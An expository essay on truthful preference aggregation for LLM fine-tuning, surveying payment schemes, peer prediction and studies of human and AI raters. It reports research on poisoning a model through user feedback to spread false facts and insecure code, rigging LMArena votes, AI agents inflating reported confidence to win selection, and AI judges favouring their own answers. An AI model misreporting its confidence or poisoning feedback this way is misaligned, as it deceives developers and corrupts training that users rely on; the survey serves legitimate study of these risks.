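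In the experiments, two simulated groups shared a Llama-2 7B model. In one task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humorous ones. In the other task, the groups cared about the quality and the faithfulness of summaries. To save computation, the researchers trained a model on each reward and chose among blends of the two. A group could overstate its size or exaggerate its differences from the other group. Both lies gave the group a model it liked better, but when the charges were applied, honesty was best in every case. These results show that the lies work on real models, but they are weaker evidence about the charges, because no people took part and the simulated groups valued money exactly as the theory assumes.

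### Weights that follow a rater's record

A platform can reward raters with influence instead of money. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) studies questions whose answers the platform learns later, such as whether a road was congested between 5:20 and 5:40 pm. In each of T rounds, N workers compare two responses to each prompt, one of them correct, and report the probability that the first is correct. The platform trains the model on a weighted average of these reports and adjusts the weights once it learns the correct answers. Each worker wants the largest possible total weight over all rounds.

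The platform's regret is the total squared error of its weighted average over all rounds, minus that of the most accurate worker. With permanently equal weights, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. If one of two workers is always right and the other always reports 50%, the average is off by 0.25 every round, and regret reaches 625 after 10,000 rounds. The median has the same problem even when everyone is honest, because the most accurate worker's report may not affect it.

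Some common ways of adjusting workers' weights encourage lying. Expectation–maximisation (EM) estimates the truth from the workers' own reports, so a worker gains weight by agreeing with the majority. Hedge uses the verified truth and multiplies a worker's weight by exp(−η·squared error), but exaggerating can still help a worker keep more weight. At η = 1, a worker who believes an answer is 80% likely to be right expects to keep 87.4% of their weight by reporting 80%, and 88.1% by reporting 90%.

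Hao and Duan instead multiply the weight by 1 − α·(squared error), averaged over the round's prompts. The same worker then expects a squared error of 0.16 if they report 80% and 0.17 if they report 90%, so exaggerating costs them weight. With a suitable α, regret is at most

3·√(T·ln(N)/2).

For the two workers above, the bound is 177 after 10,000 rounds. It is much less useful over short periods. With five workers, it allows an average excess error per round of 0.12 over 500 rounds, but 0.60 over 20 rounds, where the maximum possible error per round is 1.

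In a second version, the platform asks only one worker per round, drawn with probability proportional to their weight. This is a random dictatorship in which workers' past reports affect their chance of being drawn, which would normally give them a reason to lie. But here a report changes that chance only through its distance from a verified fact. Hao and Duan prove that honesty is still optimal and that regret still grows only with √T.

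In simulations with five workers, the most accurate one had over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds when all five reported. When only one reported per round, the most accurate worker's share took 2,500 rounds to get close to 80%. Hao and Duan also trained GPT-2 to classify a radio channel as busy or idle, using recorded transmissions and 20 rounds of 20,000 examples each. Training with their rule corrected more of the original model's mistakes than training with any alternative, and the median came second. However, this measure ignores questions that the original model answered correctly and the trained model got wrong.

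The theory assumes that workers want influence for its own sake. Someone who wants to change the model could earn a large weight with accurate answers and use it for one false answer that matters to them. In the last round, a report no longer affects any weight the worker cares about, so even a slight interest in the result would make them lie. A worker with a poor record might also start again under a new name. The platform can give newcomers a low weight, but this delays good ones too. With five workers and 500 rounds, a newcomer who starts with a tenth of a rival's weight may need about 215 rounds to overtake them, even if the newcomer's average squared error is 0.2 lower.

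### Check questions with known answers

A developer who can't verify every answer can hide questions with known answers among the others and pay a bonus to raters who do well on them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses this as a contract with a rater who wants money and dislikes effort, but doesn't care how the model behaves.

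If a rater's effort were fixed, the chance of misjudging the rater would fall exponentially with the number of check questions, n. But raters respond to the test by cutting their effort until they only just expect to pass, so the developer's loss from not observing effort shrinks only like 1/√(n·log n). Going from 25 check questions to 100 reduces this loss by a factor of about 2.4.

Liu and colleagues conclude that check questions must look like ordinary questions and have answers that are beyond doubt. They propose using the comparisons for which an existing reward model's prediction is most certain. On most of six datasets, the model agreed with the human label on over 90% of the most certain tenth of comparisons. In an experiment with 90 people on the survey platform Prolific, Liu and colleagues compared these hidden checks with obvious ones, such as "Please select the first option".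 They split the participants into those who passed every check and those who failed at least one. The two groups' accuracy on the remaining comparisons differed more with the hidden checks than with the obvious ones.

A rater who wants to influence the model can pass these checks and still lie on contested questions, because the developer chooses check questions on which almost everyone agrees. In the running example, each pair splits the raters two to one, so no pair could serve as a check. If the developer uses a reward model to choose the questions, raters' pay also depends on agreeing with that model, even where it is confidently wrong.

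Developers can't give check questions to ordinary users, who write their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest showing users one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model 70% of the time and careless ones choose at random, someone who picks it 60% of the time is probably paying attention about half the time. The developer then discards the answers of inattentive users. But this method can't distinguish a careless user from an attentive one who prefers each model half the time. Users who understand the filter may therefore vote for the stronger model to keep their influence.

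### Paying raters for agreement with their peers

Peer prediction checks a rater's answers against other raters' answers instead of known answers. The simplest version pays raters for giving the same answer as somebody else, which encourages them to report whatever they expect most people to say. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) avoids this by comparing answers about different pairs.

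Suppose a rater says that A is better than B. The developer finds one peer who compared a third option, C, with B and another who compared C with A. The rater earns a bonus if the first peer prefers C and pays a penalty if the second does. If all raters judge the same underlying quality, and make fewer mistakes when the difference in quality is larger, an honest preference for A over B is evidence that C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. Honesty is therefore the best reply to honest peers. If everyone answers at random, the average payment is zero.

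Chen and colleagues selected 249 people with similar backgrounds from a larger dataset and tested the method on their rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Over 75% of these people would have received a positive payment for their real answers, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to whole rankings. A rater gains a point for each pair that they and a peer put in the same order, and loses one for each pair they order differently. If all raters see noisy versions of one true order, honesty gives a rater the best chance of reaching any given payment. This matters if the developer rehires only people who score above some threshold. But raters could earn at least as much by all submitting the same arbitrary ranking. To make this harder, the developer can shuffle and rephrase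 the responses for each rater, although raters could still agree to put the shortest answer first.

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model is to give a certain answer, before and after reading a second model's answer to the same question. The second model's score is the natural logarithm of the later probability divided by the earlier one. If its answer raises the probability from 20% to 60%, it scores log 3, or about 1.1. If its answer lowers the probability from 20% to 10%, it scores about −0.7.

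When all the models share the same beliefs about how their answers are related, honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a higher expected score. If their beliefs differ, this still holds approximately when many models and experts drawn from the same population take part. The theorems cover a model that lies on its own, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. The scores affect a model's behaviour only if developers train it on them or it tries to raise them.

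To test the method, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The questions came from a set of about 37,000 on subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. The questions had correct answers, even though the training didn't use them, so the experiment doesn't show what the method would reward on a question of taste.

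### When no answer is correct

If raters disagree about values, peer prediction can pay them to lie. Take Rater 1's choice between A and B under the bonus and penalty described above, with Raters 2 and 3 as the peers:

| Comparing C with B | Comparing C with A | Payment if Rater 1 says A | Payment if Rater 1 says B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 2 prefers B | Rater 3 prefers C | −2 | 2 |
| Rater 3 prefers C | Rater 2 prefers C | 0 | 0 |

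On average, Rater 1 loses 1 by honestly reporting a preference for A and earns 1 by claiming to prefer B. Under the payment for whole rankings, Rater 1 gets −2 in total for honestly reporting ABC and 2 for copying Rater 2's BCA. *Carrot and Stick* acknowledges that the method may fail for polarised preferences, such as political opinions, and that it assumes raters care only about payment and don't try to distort the ranking.

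Higher payments don't solve this problem. In a large pool, one rater has so little effect on the model that even a small payment would matter more to them than the result. But in a dispute over values, this payment would push them towards the answers they expect from their peers, and a larger payment would push them harder. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that labellers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. Check questions can expose inattention, and track records or peer payments can deter people who lie for money, but someone who lies for a cause may accept lower pay. VCG charges don't require a correct answer and can deter even this person, but only if some sum of money would outweigh the cause for them and the developer can collect that sum.

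Hao and Duan make their argument for questions whose answers can be checked later. California's transport department measures traffic with nearly 40,000 detectors in the road but releases the data only after a delay, so a platform can use drivers' reports at the time and check them afterwards. Adjusting the weight of each driver's reports also avoids paying every driver for every answer. The same approach could suit comparisons of forecasts, or of factual claims that an expert will eventually check. In such cases, raters report what they believe rather than what they want, and a developer who can verify the answers doesn't need a voting rule that treats all opinions equally. But a good record on traffic or forecasts shows only that a rater reports facts accurately. It doesn't give a developer a reason to trust the same rater's answer on how a model should discuss abortion, or to give that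 answer extra weight.

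## How human and AI raters behave, alone and in groups

The guarantees in earlier sections mostly apply to one person who has settled preferences, works out which report serves them best and submits it through a single account. Real raters often differ from this, and the difference can matter more than the choice of rule.

### Attempts to shift a model or a ranking

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested how far one user could shift a model using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 10% of them from a simulated attacker who wanted the model to accept invented facts. Given a true and a false statement, the model chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the attacker's prompts. Its general knowledge scores barely changed.

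The number of bad votes mattered more than their share. In a version with false financial news, the attacker supplied 100 examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, and the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without an attack. The ordinary feedback was about other subjects, so it did little to counteract the attacker's. In earlier sections, one rater's influence shrinks as the pool grows, but an aggregation rule has nothing to combine if only one person gives feedback on a subject.

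The attack was weaker when the model wrote its own answers. Invented facts and false news appeared only when the attacker supplied far more feedback. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were bad, these falsehoods appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to promote and appeared in 60% of the model's solutions. With a different training method, the model chose the false statement about 11% of the time. Hillel and colleagues note that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test.

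Public rankings give people another reason to manipulate votes, since a high position is good publicity. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied the site now known as LMArena, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. They added simulated votes to about 1.7 million past ones, without touching the live site. With 20,000 extra votes, a manipulator raised the target model by about 4 places on average when voting only in contests that included it, and by about 10 when using every contest.

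The second strategy raised one model by 5 or 6 places even when that model never appeared in the new contests. In Gibbard's terms, the ranking isn't localized, because votes comparing two models can change the rank of a third. Another 100,000 votes from ordinary users reduced the gain by only about one place. Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results still left a gain of 6 or 7 places. This filter also removes honest votes from people with unusual tastes.

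### Lying when honesty is best, and the reverse

People also misreport when they have nothing to gain. Many medical students in the United States get their hospital training posts through a matching system in which an honest ranking is their best strategy. In *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match* (2018), Rees-Jones and Skowronek gave 1,714 students a similar task online, immediately after they took part in the real match. According to *Rankings-Dependent Preferences* (2023), a significant fraction still didn't report truthfully, although the match's organisers invest heavily in tutorials. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) calls such misreporting widespread and cites an experiment in which people were more honest under a manipulable rule than under a strategyproof one.

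Some of these people may not understand the rule. Others may be protecting themselves from disappointment. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) explores this explanation: if someone ranks a popular school first and doesn't get in, it may hurt more than if they had never hoped for it. The same paper cites a 2017 finding by Shengwu Li that most mistakes disappear when people take turns choosing from what is left. For random dictatorship, a developer could similarly draw the rater first and tell them their choice is final. But training data usually comes from many people long before anyone knows whose answer will count.

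Some people also tell the truth when lying would earn them money. In a standard experiment that *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) describes, participants roll a die in private and receive, for example, $50 if they report a six. The experimenter can't check any single report but can compare the share of reported sixes with the expected one in six, and this comparison shows that a fair number of people report honestly. People may therefore lie less under a manipulable rule than the theory allows. This doesn't help much against the few people who care most about the result, who are the ones a developer has to worry about.

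### Answers without a settled preference

The definition of strategyproofness compares a rater's report with their true ranking, but a rater may not have one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* analysed ratings on a 100-point scale in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. The typical rater gave scores at least 15 points apart to 56% of the pairs of very similar exchanges they had rated in PRISM, and to 37% in PluriHarms. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 44 such conflicts over identical content, the study attributed 57% to raters having no real preference and 32% to raters making one up on the spot. The last two percentages apply only to these conflicts, not to ratings in general.

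Direct comparisons are also unstable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases, and in only 59% of the 29 cases where their original preference had been slight. The sample is small. In the running example, Rater 1 values A and B almost equally, so a developer who sees only a report that swaps them can't tell whether Rater 1 lied strategically or had a change of mind.

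An accidental swap affects the outcome the same way a deliberate one does. If Rater 1 reports BAC by mistake, B wins for certain under a rule that selects the Condorcet winner, but under random dictatorship the mistake shifts only Rater 1's third of the probability to B. A rule that limits what a liar can gain may therefore also limit the damage from careless answers.

In a large pool, random mistakes would mostly cancel out, but the inconsistencies in PluriHarms leaned in one direction. Less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the others. Some of them may have applied a different standard or misunderstood the task. Strategyproofness doesn't help with any of this, because removing a reason to lie doesn't give raters a preference they lack.

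### AI raters that respond to incentives

Language models can behave much like the calculating rater when their instructions describe a payoff. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six AI agents propose sources for 200 web searches. A coordinator selected the two agents that reported the highest confidence. The researchers kept the proposals and the agents' original confidence fixed, then asked the agents to report their confidence again under different payoffs.

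| Payoff described to the agents | Average change in reported confidence (scale 0 to 1) | Eligible agents that crossed the selection cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Benefit from selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Benefit from selection and a reward for accuracy | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The accuracy reward fails near the cutoff. An agent that exaggerates by d loses an amount proportional to d², which is tiny when d is small, but gains the whole benefit of selection if it crosses the cutoff. When agents had a tool that calculated the payoff of each possible report, an even larger share of them, 75.3%, crossed. Payments that cancelled the benefit of selection reduced that share to 2.1%. Adding a charge for displacing other agents and a reward for useful results reduced it to 0.8%. These payments require the developer to check some answers and to know what selection is worth to an agent.

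The experiment shows that AI agents can act on an incentive, but it doesn't show that ordinary AI judges have one. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that AI agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people in comparable matching experiments. But strategyproofness didn't reliably predict their honesty. Top trading cycles, which is strategyproof, did not always produce more truthful reports than a rule that isn't strategyproof.

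Whether an AI voter can find a lie that helps it also depends on the voting rule. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that checks every possible ballot in small elections. It cites a study of more than 100,000 neural networks, which found that the Borda count was comparatively easy to learn to manipulate and instant-runoff voting comparatively hard. Under idealised conditions, standard reward models rank responses by Borda score, so they are also comparatively easy to learn to manipulate.

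### AI raters that favour their relatives

An AI judge can also distort the result even when it gains nothing by doing so. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight current models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. On average, each model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked it. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for one Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the average slightly, so the judges were probably responding more to style or reasoning than to a name.

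Other researchers dispute how much of this is favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge that can't solve a problem may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. The paper therefore compared how often judges voted for their own inferior answers with how often they voted for equally inferior answers from other models. With this control, only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges and found that 8 favoured their own answers, 9 were biased against them and 3 were close to neutral.

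Poor judgement could explain part of the medical result, but probably not all of it. A judge that ranks answers almost at random will place its own weak answer too high, near the middle, which may explain how the Qwen models ranked their own answers. Random errors would also make a judge rank its own strong answer too low, but Claude Opus 5, whose answers the panel ranked best, placed its own about one place higher than the other judges did.

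AI judges also favour answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four families of open models, with no model judging its own answers. Each family's judge supported that family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. Much of the difference was correlated with how predictable the judge found the text. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges also favour "student" models trained on data those judges had generated.

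Strategyproofness offers no protection here, because a judge that prefers familiar prose reports this preference honestly. Random dictatorship would weight the preference by the judge's share of the pool. The developer therefore has to decide which judges to include and how many of each. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a balanced panel. The judges also chose a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

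### Many copies, few votes

A developer can run one AI judge thousands of times, but the copies tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of models and prompts, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent judges. Even a thousand such judges would be worth less than 2.8. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family adds more than a new prompt, but not much.

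Judges on other panels also make the same errors, so a panel provides less evidence than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, which would be expected less than once in the whole set if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and varying the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

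These studies measure errors, but copies of an AI rater will also share tastes, so the limit on what a single rater can gain is too low for a group of copies. Under a soft policy with 1,000 raters, three responses and a tilt strength of 10, the tighter form of the earlier limit means that one rater can raise their expected utility by at most 0.01. The limit rises to 0.10 for 10 raters who act as one, and to 0.76 for 100. An AI judge that supplies most of the labels can decide every majority contest, however many human raters also take part.

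### Deals between raters

Raters with separate interests can also coordinate. In the earlier pairing, Rater 1's opponent ranks the responses CBA and also values B at 0.9. When the developer draws one of the two under random dictatorship, each gets an average utility of 0.5 if both reported honestly, and 0.9 if both named B. The developer draws one of them with probability 2/n, so agreeing to name B raises each one's expected utility by 0.8/n. Such a deal benefits both raters whenever they each value the shared second choice at more than half as much as their favourite and give their worst response no value.

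The agreement is fragile if reports are secret. If Rater 1 names A while the opponent keeps the agreement, Rater 1 gets an average of 0.95 instead of 0.9 when the developer draws one of them. The opponent has the same incentive to break the agreement, so the two raters need to trust each other or have a way to check the reports. A company that controls both accounts doesn't have this problem, and neither do copies of one AI model following the same instructions.

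If the deal affects only the two partners, it is harmless and useful, because it recovers a compromise that random dictatorship misses. Other people gain if they value B more than the average of A and C, and lose if they value it less. Rater 2, who ranks BCA with the same values of 1, 0.9 and 0, gains 1.1/n. Rater 3, who ranks CAB, loses 1.9/n, which is more than the two partners gain combined. Users who never rate anything can lose in the same way, even if every rater joins the deal.

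Changing the lottery won't remove the problem. No other anonymous rule is both strategyproof and ex post efficient. Under the random-pair rule with three responses, each partner still gains about 0.27/n from the same agreement. Rater 1 stops backing A over B, and in return the opponent stops backing C over B.

Raters can make more deals if they can pay each other. In the original example with three raters, if Rater 1 named B under random dictatorship, Rater 2 would gain 0.333 and Rater 1 would lose only 0.033. Both would be better off if Rater 2 paid Rater 1 anything worth between these two amounts, but Rater 3 would lose 0.3.

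### What fake accounts can buy

A person with several accounts acts as a coalition whose members always keep their agreements. How much influence the extra accounts give them depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose 505 of 1,000 raters report the ranking ABC and 495 report BAC, and someone who prefers B opens 11 fake accounts that also report BAC. The soft policy in the table uses average Borda points and a base model that gives all three responses equal probability.

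| Rule | B's probability before | B's probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 49.5% | 50.0% |
| Random-pair rule | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| Soft policy, β = 10 | 47.5% | 50.2% |
| Randomized Copeland rule | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Maximal lottery | 0% | 100% |

The maximal lottery gives all the probability to whichever of A and B more raters prefer, so 11 accounts are enough to reverse the result. The randomized Copeland rule also changes abruptly, even though it is strategyproof. But if 900 raters preferred A and only 100 preferred B, 11 accounts would change nothing under either rule, and the manipulator would need 801 to reverse the majority. Under random dictatorship, the same 11 accounts would still raise B's probability from 10% to 11%. A few added accounts can therefore always shift a proportional lottery slightly, but they can shift a majority rule only when the contest is close,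 and then by a lot.

The random-pair rule caps each response's probability, so even someone with a huge number of accounts can't raise a favourite above the cap. But they can still push the probability of a response they dislike towards zero.

A developer might try to make duplicate accounts useless by drawing with equal probability from all responses that at least one account ranks first. A second account that ranks A first then doesn't change the draw, but one that ranks B first can help Rater 1, just as a false report did in the earlier example of this rule.

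A rater can gain more from fake accounts than from false reports. Suppose 1,000 raters split evenly between the three favourites under random dictatorship. If a rater with Rater 1's utilities opens 99 extra accounts and reports honestly through all of them, their expected utility rises by 0.033. In an earlier example with the same number of raters, a false report under a manipulable soft policy gained 0.0013. The strategyproof rule with unverified accounts is therefore more open to abuse than the manipulable rule with one account per person. Fake accounts can also weaken payment schemes, because under peer prediction they can serve as peers for one another and confirm each other's answers.

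Looking for suspicious behaviour is a poor substitute for checking identities. Min and colleagues note that manipulators can spread their votes over several accounts, which makes unusual users harder to detect. And someone who reports their real preferences from every account may show no unusual behaviour. The developer needs to know that each account belongs to a different person, even if the reports stay confidential.

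Verifying raters' identities doesn't stop them from selling their votes or following a campaign's instructions. It also can't show who made the judgement. If a hundred verified contractors all let the same chatbot choose for them, the developer in effect has one rater.
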